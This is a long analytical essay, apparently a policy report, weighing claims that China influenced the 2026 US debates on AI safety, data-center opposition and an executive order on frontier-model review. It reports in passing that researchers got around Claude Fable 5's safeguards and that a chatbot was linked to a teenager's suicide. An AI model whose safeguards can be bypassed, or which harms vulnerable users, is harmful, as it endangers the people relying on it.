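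Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, objected that Tsinghua has "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party". He also noted that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus AI, a startup whose founders had already moved to Singapore, and had stopped the founders from leaving China during its review. He argued that Beijing was shutting American companies out while Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table to help decide how America handles the same technology".

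The Manus case is evidence that Beijing treats AI companies as strategic assets, and it is a good reason to doubt that China would open its laboratories to foreign inspectors. But the two speakers only took part in a livestreamed discussion and had no vote on anything. Harrigan's point would be stronger against a body that writes rules.

The *Washington Post* also said, in an editorial against Sanders's "AI cooperation fantasy", that the two Chinese academics had argued for involving the UN in creating guardrails. Pekingnology's transcript hardly supports this. Xue mentioned the UN bodies as examples of efforts that were falling short, and Zeng mentioned that he had once briefed the Security Council, but neither asked the UN to write rules. Fox News had better evidence for the same charge, since Zeng helped develop UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and has called for mandatory safety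 frameworks. His UNESCO work shows a Chinese scientist helping to write international norms, though the recommendation is not binding.

Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, was more careful than most critics. He thought Sanders's concerns about AI were overstated but said he respected them. He also said Americans should be asking about child safety, effects on communities and lost jobs. He objected to partnering "with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party in those discussions". He did not say that Beijing directs Sanders, so his objection is not quite the influence claim. He seemed more worried that such an event gives the Party standing in an American debate.

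That worry has some basis. A week later, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, presented the evening as "a rare alignment between Chinese and American scholars". Its summary also credits Xue with proposing mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk. In the transcript, he only suggested that scientists work together on standards, technology and protocols. Mutual recognition would be a much bigger step, because each country would have to accept the other's safety tests. Xue's institute got some publicity from the event and used it to promote a proposal the American audience had not heard.

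The accusation of Chinese influence came from the technology industry and conservative media. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* reports that Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning". That word alone is too vague to test. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defense company Palantir, went further and said China was "desperate to use the left" to set America back, though he found it hard to tell whether the left was on China's side or just naive. If he cannot tell, he has no evidence that China is directing the left. Stoll's article adds that Tsinghua works with the Chinese military and has links to cyber-espionage, including attacks on Alaskan networks around trade talks in 2018. These are serious concerns for anyone considering a joint laboratory with Tsinghua, but they don't connect Xue, a policy scholar, with the hacking, or Sanders with the Chinese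 government.

None of these critics produced evidence of a payment or an instruction from China, and the timing counts against their accusation. Tegmark and Krueger had organised their public warnings three years before the panel. Sanders had proposed a moratorium on AI data centers in December 2025 and introduced a bill in March 2026, so he did not get the idea of slowing AI from this panel.

Grogan's column combined all three claims. He wrote that "one might wonder whose side he's really on", and argued that if America slows down, China will catch up and then start "setting the terms". In his account, China would shape the rules by overtaking the United States in the market, without needing an international body. But his claim that slowing down would help China was about the data center bill, which would bind only the United States. He did not discuss an agreement that would slow both countries.

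Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, called the panel "crazy" because of China's record of stealing intellectual property and spying, according to Fox's *McCormick calls Sanders AI cooperation with China crazy*. The panel was livestreamed to the public, so there was little to steal from it. His concern would apply to joint technical work, though, since people might also learn something about hacking from a method for testing how a model could help a hacker. Supporters of such work would have to say which results they would share.

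### The replies

Sanders answered on the day of the event, telling reporters that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, then "leading scientists in America can sit down with leading scientists in China" (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). He also said that the two countries could compete and still cooperate on safety. The comparison with Trump is a good answer to anyone who thinks contact with Chinese officials is disloyal in itself. It is weaker against Sobolik, who could reply that a president represents an opposing government and has something to bargain with when he meets Xi, whereas a panel of people who already agree with each other is not a negotiation.

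In July, Reuters reported that Washington and Beijing were preparing formal talks on AI, and that Bessent would probably lead the American side. Sanders wrote "Better late than never", according to Webull's *Bernie Sanders Says Critics Were Wrong After Report Reveals US-China AI Talks*. He had a point about talking to China, but Bessent still thought America should set the standard. In May, Bessent had said that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. An official can hold talks on that basis while rejecting everything Sanders wants from them.

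Xue replied that it is an "inaccurate narrative" that the United States and China are in an AI race. He said the race is a global one to build the best model that is also safe and reliable, and that a disruptive invention could change who leads it. He accepted that the two governments are rivals, so he proposed "safe zones" where they have common interests, with safety research as the obvious candidate.

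The first part of this is hard to accept as it stands. China's own 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and a government that forbids the sale of a startup is treating AI as a national matter. Harrigan's example works better against Xue than it did against Sanders. However, the safe zones don't depend on Xue being right about the race, because two countries can compete hard and still both want to know how to stop a model from helping terrorists.

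Tegmark gave two answers to the question of China. One came when Sanders asked about companies that oppose child protection laws on the grounds that America would lose the race. Tegmark talked about a mother whose son had killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot, and said it made "absolutely no sense" to keep such products legal because of China. This is persuasive for chatbots for children, because it is hard to see how a law against them would make the United States lose its lead in frontier models. It doesn't address the objection to rules that would slow the development of those models.

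Tegmark also argued that if nobody can control superintelligence, the country that builds it first will only be the first to lose control. Both governments want to stay in power, he reasoned, so both have a reason to hold back and to stop everyone else, even if they don't trust each other. He compared them to Reagan and Gorbachev, who didn't trust each other but knew that a nuclear attack would be suicide. The comparison is less reassuring than he made it sound, because fear of nuclear war kept both sides from using their weapons but not from building tens of thousands of them. His argument also depends on both governments believing that control would fail. A government that thought its own engineers could control superintelligence would still want to build it first, and Tegmark described the belief that control would fail as one that national security circles had yet to adopt.

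Krueger said that "what about China?" was one of the two most common responses he gets when he says AI should slow down. He replied that the United States had never asked China to stop. He is right that nobody can know China's answer until someone asks. Still, an offer would test only whether Beijing would sign an agreement, and critics like Dodge and Hochberg doubt that it would comply with one. Xue's account of Chinese regulation slightly supports their doubts. If Chinese regulators prefer cooperating with companies to punishing them heavily, the same written rule could restrict American developers more than Chinese ones.

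Brendan Steinhauser takes the danger of AI seriously but does not share Sanders's tone towards China. He runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that tries to persuade conservative audiences that safety and competition both matter. He told Axios, in *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, that the government must talk to China "from a position of strength", and that the Chinese Communist Party is "obviously" an adversary. This position is coherent, since governments often negotiate arms agreements with adversaries. It also makes it harder to attribute concern about AI to Chinese influence. Tegmark joked about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", referring to Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon, who has called AI one of the most dangerous technologies in history.

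### What official ties show

Most of the case against the panel relied on the inference that, because Xue and Zeng advise the Chinese state and China is an adversary, what they say is false or dangerous to listen to. Harrigan's version would apply to nearly all Chinese academics, because every public university in mainland China has a Party committee. If such ties disqualify someone, no American could usefully discuss AI with any professor there.

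The Chinese scientists' official positions are a reason to doubt some of their statements but not others. Xue chairs a committee that helped to shape China's system, and the audience has mostly his word that the system has supported the country's AI industry "in a balanced way", so that claim needs independent evidence. Zeng's positions matter much less to his statement that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence safe, because Krueger and Tegmark, who do not advise Beijing, said the same that evening.

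Zeng's weakest argument was mathematical, not political. He said that provably safe AI may be impossible, and cited Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who showed that no formal system can settle every mathematical question and no general procedure can decide them all. Those results rule out a single method that could check every possible program, but they don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Knowing who employs Zeng does not help a listener find this mistake.

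A more careful critic could say that an adversary's advisers can serve its interests without lying, by choosing which true things to mention. There are signs of this in the transcript. Xue ended with the "AI divide" between rich and poor countries, which China had pressed at the UN. He listed China's 2023 measures on generative AI among its responses to new technology, but did not mention that they require models to reflect "core socialist values". He also spoke of rules to make sure that online information is "accurate" and "true" without saying who decides. Sanders asked neither man about censorship, though the answers would have been useful to the critics as well.

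The ties show that a speaker's statements may follow state policy and that he may not be free to contradict it in public, but not whether he believes what he says. On superintelligence, Xue and Zeng seem to have gone further than their government, which had put no comparable limit on its own developers. The Tsinghua summary of the evening does not mention superintelligence. Perhaps the institute thought it unimportant, but the official account would more likely have included the message if it had been scripted.

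Even a true warning could hurt the United States if Americans acted on it and the Chinese did not. That harm would come from one-sided restraint, and it would be just as great whatever the nationality of the person giving the warning. Xue's posts don't show whether China would keep an agreement.

The scientists' official ties are part of their appeal to people who want China to restrain its own companies. A Chinese scientist with no access to government might speak more freely, but would have less chance of changing anything in Beijing. Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, argued in May that the two governments should begin talking that week. "There will never be a good time for U.S.-China AI diplomacy," he wrote. His earlier study of China's AI safety association also gives him reason to be cautious about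 how much such experts can influence their government.

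## Claims that China is behind the campaign against US data centers

The critics of Sanders's panel had no evidence that China had paid or directed anyone. Less than three weeks later, on 18 May 2026, Sam Lyman claimed in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) to have found such evidence about the opposition to data centers, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI models. Members of Congress used his findings in several requests for investigation over the next four months.

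This is the best-documented version of the influence claim. Chinese operators tried to stir up American opposition to data centers, but the evidence that China pays for that opposition, directs it or has changed many minds is much weaker.

### The moratorium bill and its Democratic critics

In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would impose a federal moratorium on new AI data centers. More than 230 organisations had demanded one in December 2025, in a letter led by the environmental group Food and Water Watch. By May, Lyman had counted at least 54 local moratoriums, as well as statewide bills in more than a dozen legislatures. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month freeze on facilities over 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. An attempt to override her veto failed on the day of Sanders's panel.

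Two Democratic senators said the federal bill would help China. Mark Warner, whose state of Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, called it "idiocy" and warned that it would give China the edge. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called it "China First" and said that Congress could adopt guardrails "without handing the win on AI to China".

Both senators were making a claim about the bill's effect, which is easy to make because the bill would bind only the United States. Someone can agree with Warner about the bill and still support a treaty that would slow construction in both countries.

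### Who wrote the report

Lyman is head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly promotes the cryptocurrency industry. He was previously chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had attacked Sanders's panel before it began. Before that, he directed public policy at Riot Platforms, a digital asset and AI infrastructure company. The institute wants the data centers built and has argued for two years that the United States must lead in computing infrastructure.

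None of this makes his evidence false. He discloses his career at the end of the report and accepts that Americans have legitimate concerns about water, energy costs and the power grid. Most of his sources are public, including tax filings, foundations' grant lists and Chinese media websites, so readers can check them against his claims. He sorts the evidence into three "vectors": foreign state media, nonprofits that the businessman Neville Roy Singham funds, and foreign billionaires.

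### Chinese state media

In October 2025 a video by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for a rise in American energy prices. *China Daily* ran a similar article in March 2026. In April *Global Times* said that American data centers faced a "difficult birth", partly because the United States depends on China for electrical equipment. The Russian broadcaster RT has promoted campaigns to ban data centers in four states. Lyman writes that the Chinese government pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers, and he cites this asymmetry as evidence of an operation.

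Nobody disputes that Chinese outlets published the articles, since they did so under their own names. The subsidy is a fair reason to think Beijing doesn't share the worries its media express to Americans. But the outlets may only have picked up a story that the American press was already covering widely. Samm Sacks, the New America scholar who criticises the race framing, told Semafor that Chinese state media were probably taking advantage of existing American narratives rather than planting them, according to the news site Domino Theory.

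Darren Linvill, who co-leads a center at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence campaigns online, doubts that the subject is a priority for Beijing. In WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story from June 2026, he says Chinese state media seem much more intent on promoting China's own data centers.

Lyman also uses state media to connect the campaign with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, the two Chinese scientists on the panel, but makes mistakes. He cites an interview with Xue that CGTN broadcast on 20 February 2025, and writes that it came "less than three months" before the panel. The panel took place fourteen months later, on 29 April 2026. Lyman seems to have put both events in the same year, because he later says that Xue repeated his position to the Senate audience "two months later".

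Lyman is also inconsistent about what Xue said in the interview, which was about DeepSeek, a company that had built a strong model with limited computing power. In CGTN's summary, Xue said that American chip restrictions had driven Chinese companies to innovate, "revealing the counterproductive nature of such tech embargoes". Lyman first correctly attributes this framing to CGTN, but later writes that Xue "called the controls 'counterproductive'". Xue may well think so, but the word comes from CGTN's paraphrase. The passage also concerns export controls, which the moratorium bill was not about and which do not appear in Lyman's summary of Xue's remarks at the Capitol.

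His evidence about Zeng is stronger, at least on governance. Zeng wrote in *China Daily* in 2022 against "the building of exclusive groups" and used Xi Jinping's slogan "community with a shared future for mankind". In 2025 CGTN interviewed him at length about whether AI governance was too Western. Zeng has clearly promoted Beijing's position on who should write the rules, and listeners should take that into account when weighing his views on that question. His articles don't show that he had any part in a campaign about data centers.

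### The Singham network

Singham is an American who lives in Shanghai. He once consulted for the Chinese company Huawei, and he sold his own company for a fortune. He has funded left-wing American nonprofits including the People's Forum, BreakThrough News and the think tank Tricontinental. Lyman cites a Fox News estimate that Singham gave about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, *The New York Times* called his operation a "global web of Chinese propaganda". The newspaper also reported that groups in the operation supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an anti-war group that his wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded.

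Singham's funding of these groups is well documented. The People's Forum acknowledged it in 2021, when it called him "a Marxist comrade". The House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairman Smith Reasserts Demands for CCP-Linked Non-Profits to Comply with Committee Oversight* (2026) cites public reporting that Singham and his wife gave one group more than $20 million between 2017 and 2022, through shell companies and donor-advised funds that hid the money's source.

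Singham had his own money and could support Chinese positions out of conviction, so the influence claim needs further evidence. To show that the Chinese state paid, Lyman relies on the Delhi police. In May 2024 they filed a charge sheet in a case about NewsClick, an Indian news outlet in Singham's network, and called the Chinese government the "ultimate paymaster". A charge sheet is an accusation that a court has yet to test, but Lyman writes in his conclusion that the payments in India "were judicially identified as flowing from the Chinese government".

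Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, went further in a letter to the Justice Department on 10 June. He describes Singham's network as a group of American nonprofits, then writes that "various investigations have found" that the Chinese government funds it (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026). In a little over three weeks, the claim had changed from a police accusation about an Indian outlet to a finding about organisations in the United States.

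Most of the publications that Lyman lists are also about other subjects. Tricontinental has opposed American chip restrictions since 2021. One of its newsletters opened by quoting a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, and an article in March 2026 said that China was overcoming the controls. The day that article appeared, a sister outlet attacked the military use of Anthropic's model Claude. Lyman takes the shared date as a sign of coordination. The *Times* had already found stronger evidence of it, since the groups shared staff and office space and had promoted one another's content hundreds of times. Coordination among the groups does not by itself show that they take orders from Beijing.

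The network's only item aimed specifically at data centers is a CodePink article from January 2026. It named two Meta sites, in Louisiana and Wyoming, and described the campaign as part of a fight against "the new Cold War on China". The December letter already had its 230 signatures when the article was published.

Lyman tried to fill this gap with a second report on 29 June. It maps 21 campaigns by the Party for Socialism and Liberation against data centers in 14 states. He calls this small socialist party the political arm of Singham's network. According to a summary of the report's data, the Bitcoin Policy Institute links these campaigns to about $23.6 billion in proposed investment that was delayed, reduced or blocked. The campaigns preceded ten local moratoriums, one permanent ban and four rejected or abandoned projects.

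This is the best evidence that people with ties to Singham had any local effect. However, a project the party opposed might have failed without its involvement. Even if all ten of those moratoriums were among the 54 that Lyman counted in May, 44 places that do not appear on his map also passed one. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) accepts that such groups have blocked data centers in one or two places, but says they did it "with the help of lots of angry locals". Masley blogs about AI and the environment and describes himself as pro-market, so he has no obvious reason to protect the party.

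### Swiss, British and Danish money

Lyman reports that six charitable organisations with foreign ties have given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups. This is the largest figure in his report, but it has little to do with China. The main donors he discusses are Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire, and the Oak Foundation, which the British billionaire Alan Parker founded and runs from Geneva. Lyman says Wyss's two organisations have put roughly $700 million into American nonprofits, and he cites testimony that Oak gave over $750 million to more than 150 American groups in a decade.

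Lyman writes that a "significant portion" of the $2 billion now goes to organisations driving the campaign against data centers, but the portion appears small based on his own numbers. He cites an American Energy Institute study that found 12 groups opposing data centers had received more than $39 million from foreign donors, mostly Swiss, British and Danish. That is about two percent of $2 billion, and it counts everything the groups received, whether or not they spent it opposing data centers.

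Lyman says the "cleanest single chain" in the public record begins with a 2024 grant of $1,255,000 from the Wyss Foundation to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform, a signatory of the December letter. The moratorium bill resembled the letter's demands and came 107 days later, a speed he thinks is typical of coordinated advocacy. The advocacy probably was coordinated, in the ordinary sense that 230 groups signed the same letter and wanted a law. But Sanders had also called for a moratorium that December, and three and a half months is not a suspiciously short time to draft a bill. A grant to one signatory the year before doesn't show that Wyss asked for the letter or the bill, let alone that China did.

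Lyman offers one connection between these donors and Beijing. Oak has funded environmental groups, one of them based in Beijing, that try to reduce the carbon emissions of China's Belt and Road infrastructure program. This money went from Europe to projects that support a Chinese policy, so it does not show that China funds American activists.

Lyman recommends a law requiring advocacy groups to reveal foreign funding, which someone could reasonably support while rejecting his account of China's role. He leaves open whether his three vectors "formally coordinate", and says that their "convergence on a single policy outcome" is already documented. But electricity customers, Swiss environmental donors and Chinese propagandists could all oppose a data center without ever having spoken to one another.

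### Covert accounts

Technology companies have found better evidence of Chinese interference than Lyman did. In June, OpenAI announced that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that used its models for covert propaganda. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls the first the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. Its operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, used software to hide their location, and asked for comments in English that would appear to come from ordinary Americans.

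They started from real news, such as a regional newspaper's reporting on a power grid operator's capacity auction, in which electricity suppliers bid to guarantee future supply. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips with the message that data centers were driving up prices and households would end up paying. Accounts that were probably fake posted the results on X, next to links to genuine news stories. The same ChatGPT users also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, and asked ChatGPT to polish work reports about how to build believable accounts and avoid detection on Facebook.

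OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial-level government clients. That would be closer to state direction than anything in Lyman's report, but OpenAI does not name the company, and its assessment leaves open whether anyone in Beijing ordered a campaign about data centers.

The second cluster mostly attacked American tariffs and what it called the US pursuit of technological dominance. Its operators specified that cartoons should show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. Other fake accounts, which OpenAI thinks belonged to the same network, falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI compares this with earlier operations against Western rare-earth companies, which researchers judged to be an attempt to damage China's competitors. Those earlier operations make it plausible that Chinese operators would also target AI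 infrastructure.

OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" for the data center campaign, and most posts it identified from the tariff campaign had little or no observable engagement. Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, told reporters that the debate "existed already" and that he saw no sign that the operation had succeeded. OpenAI's statement that the campaigns failed is more credible because the company needs data centers and was itself a target, which gave it reason to make the threat look serious.

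X published a larger number in August. It said it had identified a farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, were posting in ways that could manipulate the debate about AI and energy (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). X did not explain how the others were being used (Zhang, 2026, *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*). In 2019, when it was called Twitter, the company found a network of about the same size, whose core accounts targeted the protests in Hong Kong.

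The posts included cartoons of data center operators enriching themselves at the public's expense, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). The headline goes well beyond what X found. Axios also notes that Elon Musk, who owns X, depends on data centers for his AI businesses. X's finding weakens Linvill's remark in June that Chinese bots weren't posting much about data centers, but 200 accounts are few for such an operation.

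### How much difference China has made

American opinion has turned sharply against data centers. Masley cites polls by the news site Heatmap in which registered voters were evenly split in August 2025 on having one built near them. By May 2026, 71 percent were against and 21 percent in favor. Much of the known Chinese activity took place in the same months, so timing alone can't rule out an effect. But fake accounts that hardly anyone noticed could not have changed the minds of tens of millions of people, and American media covered the same electricity prices every week.

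Investors have nonetheless blamed China for particular defeats. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is investing in a giant data center in Utah, told Fox News that his staff had examined internet addresses and found "two cells" in the state. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates. Both denied it. Gabi Finlayson, a senior partner at Elevate, said, "We are certainly not a Chinese cell."

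The nonprofit's communications director said O'Leary had spoken of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. O'Leary did not answer NPR's requests for comment. He later agreed to cut the project to a quarter of its planned size, after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns. Several groups in Lyman's report also denied Chinese funding or involvement when *The Washington Post* asked them.

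Linvill said he could not rule out that China was quietly paying influencers or others to oppose data centers, but thought it had no need to. Ryan Fedasiuk, who has himself warned about Chinese influence over AI standards, objected to the accusation on political grounds. He wrote on X that telling hundreds of millions of Americans that the Chinese Communist Party paid for their opinions "is not a winning political message". His objection was about persuasion and leaves open whether the accusation is true.

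### Congress and the Justice Department

Congress was investigating Singham before data centers became the issue. In April 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, asked Bessent and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to examine tax-exempt groups with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party (House Ways and Means Committee, *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations*, 2026). The request concerned political activity by charities. Lyman's report then gave lawmakers a reason to extend such inquiries to AI.

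On 4 June Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two colleagues asked FBI Director Kash Patel and the president's science advisers for a briefing by 18 June. They cited investigations that had allegedly found a "coordinated effort to slow U.S. growth in AI development", according to Gizmodo's *Republicans claim anti data center movement is a Chinese psy op* (2026). One investigation was Lyman's, and the other came from Power the Future, an energy advocacy group that opposes environmental organisations. Power The Future's *Get the Truth* blames national environmental groups and billionaire donors for the opposition, which is a different accusation from saying that China directs it. E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition* noted that the cited reports relied on funding relationships, overlapping messages and perceived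 ideological alignment.

When asked that day whether China was funding the movement, President Trump said he was not worried and that he had had "a great meeting with China", according to ThreatCluster's *Republicans investigate China's alleged funding of US data* (2026). His interior secretary, Doug Burgum, had told an audience in May that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money".

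Cotton's letter came six days after Guthrie's and asked for a full Justice Department investigation. On 21 July six House Republicans asked the department to examine whether any organisation engaged in public advocacy on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA (Office of Representative Gooden, 2026). Taken literally, the request would include Nvidia, which has publicly opposed the controls. But FARA does not require Americans to register merely because they agree with a foreign government.

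Lyman repeated his findings on 15 September before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee and added X's figures. He also cautioned against treating every opponent of data centers as part of a foreign campaign, saying that "two things can be true at once," according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026). Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat on the panel, agreed that foreign influence deserved scrutiny, but said Congress should also look at Trump's foreign business relationships and his administration's handling of advanced chip exports.

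Eight days later, Smith and Moolenaar asked the IRS to investigate whether nonprofits had broken the conditions of their tax exemption by "peddling disinformation campaigns against U.S. data center construction". The letter cites both OpenAI and the Bitcoin Policy Institute, according to *Letter to IRS to investigate and revoke tax exempt status*, an entry in a list of such inquiries compiled by ICNL, a group that studies nonprofit law. The letter's case depends on both sources, because OpenAI found fake accounts but did not connect them with any American nonprofit, while Lyman described real nonprofits but had no proof that China ran them.

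Smith has claimed to have that proof. NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties* quotes him as saying that investigators had "tracked down Chinese money" in nonprofits that organise protests against data centers. But the money his committee described in May came from Singham and his wife. Singham is an American living in Shanghai, and living there doesn't make his money the Chinese government's. Bank records of payments from a Chinese state body would greatly strengthen the influence claim.

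Democrats object to using the tax authorities in this way. On 1 September the Office of Representative Doggett (2026) released a letter complaining that the IRS had answered none of sixteen questions about its "weaponization" against tax-exempt organisations. American charities may argue about public policy, though the law limits their lobbying and forbids them to campaign for candidates. An investigation prompted by a group's opinion of data centers could therefore discourage lawful speech even if it ended without a penalty.

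In the most serious inquiry, a federal grand jury in Manhattan is investigating Singham for alleged financial crimes and has issued subpoenas, according to unnamed sources quoted in *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding* (Nomani, 2026). No charges appear to have followed by early December 2026. When Lyman wrote in May, none of the network's groups had faced a FARA charge or lost its tax exemption. He attributed this to a policy choice and thought public reporting already met the legal threshold. A conviction for fraud or money laundering would reveal much less about who directs the groups than a FARA conviction would.

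### Whether the evidence reaches advocates of international rules

None of this evidence shows China funding or directing people who campaign for international AI rules. The fake accounts posted about electricity bills and the power grid. They came closest to discussing governance in the tariff campaign, where they accused the United States of seeking "rule-making power". Beijing makes similar complaints at the UN, but the posts OpenAI describes did not promote a treaty or any American who supports one.

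Lyman's financial evidence has the same limit. The recipients he names are mostly environmental, anti-war and left-wing groups. He mentions the AI Now Institute, the research group that criticises the race framing, because it published a guide to fighting data centers through state and local policy, but he describes the campaign's "intellectual layer" as domestic. He does not name Max Tegmark or David Krueger, the other two speakers on Sanders's panel.

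Lyman and Cotton both use the panel to connect the two groups. Lyman calls it "the culmination of an influence campaign", and Cotton included it in his letter about data centers. Sanders supports both causes, but most people who support one have no need to support the other. A Utah family worried about its electricity bill can oppose a data center without having any view on superintelligence, and a scientist who fears superintelligence may not object to a data center that runs chatbots.

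Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank that studies China, described a subtler kind of influence at the September hearing. He said that Beijing "cannot simply command" an American activist or university, and instead builds relationships by offering access to officials, research partners, data and funding. This description fits advocates of international rules better than it fits local protesters, because people who want an agreement with China usually have to meet Chinese officials and scientists. Someone who values those meetings might, for example, avoid criticising Chinese censorship without being told to. That is a real risk, and disclosing funding and travel would help outsiders judge it. But IANS's account of the hearing contains no example of such influence among advocates of AI rules.

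Lyman does not rule out an agreement with China either. He begins by saying that, depending on how the technology advances, a time may come when the two countries "must engage in bilateral negotiations to ensure safe AI development". Until then, he wants Americans to filter foreign influence out of their discussions. He disagrees with Sanders about when to talk to China and which Chinese voices to listen to.

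## The postponed executive order, Kimi K3 and the US lead

On 21 May 2026, three days after Lyman published his first report on data centers, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he thought it might cause the United States to lose its lead over China. This was the effect claim alone, with no suggestion that Beijing was behind the order. The argument was that government review of American models before release would slow American companies but not Chinese ones.

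The order would have applied only in the United States, so it can't show what a treaty would do. But the delay was limited to 90 days, which makes the claim easier to test. Whether 90 days would matter depends on how far ahead American companies are and how much Chinese companies rely on American models to keep up.

### The order Trump called off

The administration took up the order after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that the company considered too good at finding software security flaws for a general release. Under the draft, developers could ask the government whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model", a category that the National Security Agency (NSA) would define with classified tests of hacking ability. They could then give officials and selected companies early access to find and fix vulnerabilities before criminals had the model. Participation was voluntary,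 and the drafters explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) called the order "about as modest a frontier-AI intervention" as the government could put on paper.

The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

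David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, had called Trump that morning. Earlier in the week, he had reportedly told officials that he would not oppose the order (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). But he now warned that voluntary review could work as licensing in practice, that a later administration could make it compulsory, and that the delays would help China.

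*The Washington Post* reported that calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also helped to persuade the president. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk called this false and said he had spoken to Trump only after the decision, and that Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. An unnamed source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". If that was the reason, he might have dropped it even if China had been years behind.

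The industry was divided. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they supported the voluntary system, while some companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favored the order, accepted that the 90 days put companies that took part at a disadvantage, since they would release their models later than companies that did not. They also doubted that the government had enough staff to test every model in time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, had pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months.

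### The order he signed

Trump signed a revised version privately on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The only other notable change gave the Secretary of Commerce a role in the consultations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works for BGR, thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document.

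*What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the total wait can be longer than 30 days because companies usually release a model to the public only after their partners have used it. Even so, the president had accepted a review in principle, and his objection about its effect on the US lead had narrowed to about two months.

Ten days later, the administration held back an American model much more forcefully. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which it described as similar in ability to Mythos. On 12 June, it announced that the government had ordered it to deny access to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending the model for every customer, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The government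 reportedly acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards.

When Trump dropped the first draft, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned of this kind of improvised intervention. The episode also weakens the argument that a month of voluntary testing would endanger the US lead, because the same government was willing to restrict a leading American model three days after its release.

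### Kimi K3 and the case against approval rules

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the model's weights by 27 July. In blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), people preferred Kimi K3's output to that of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also cost roughly 40 percent less.

Sacks called this "concerning" the next day. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, he said America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models in advance. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, adding that the rest of the world would not follow American rules.

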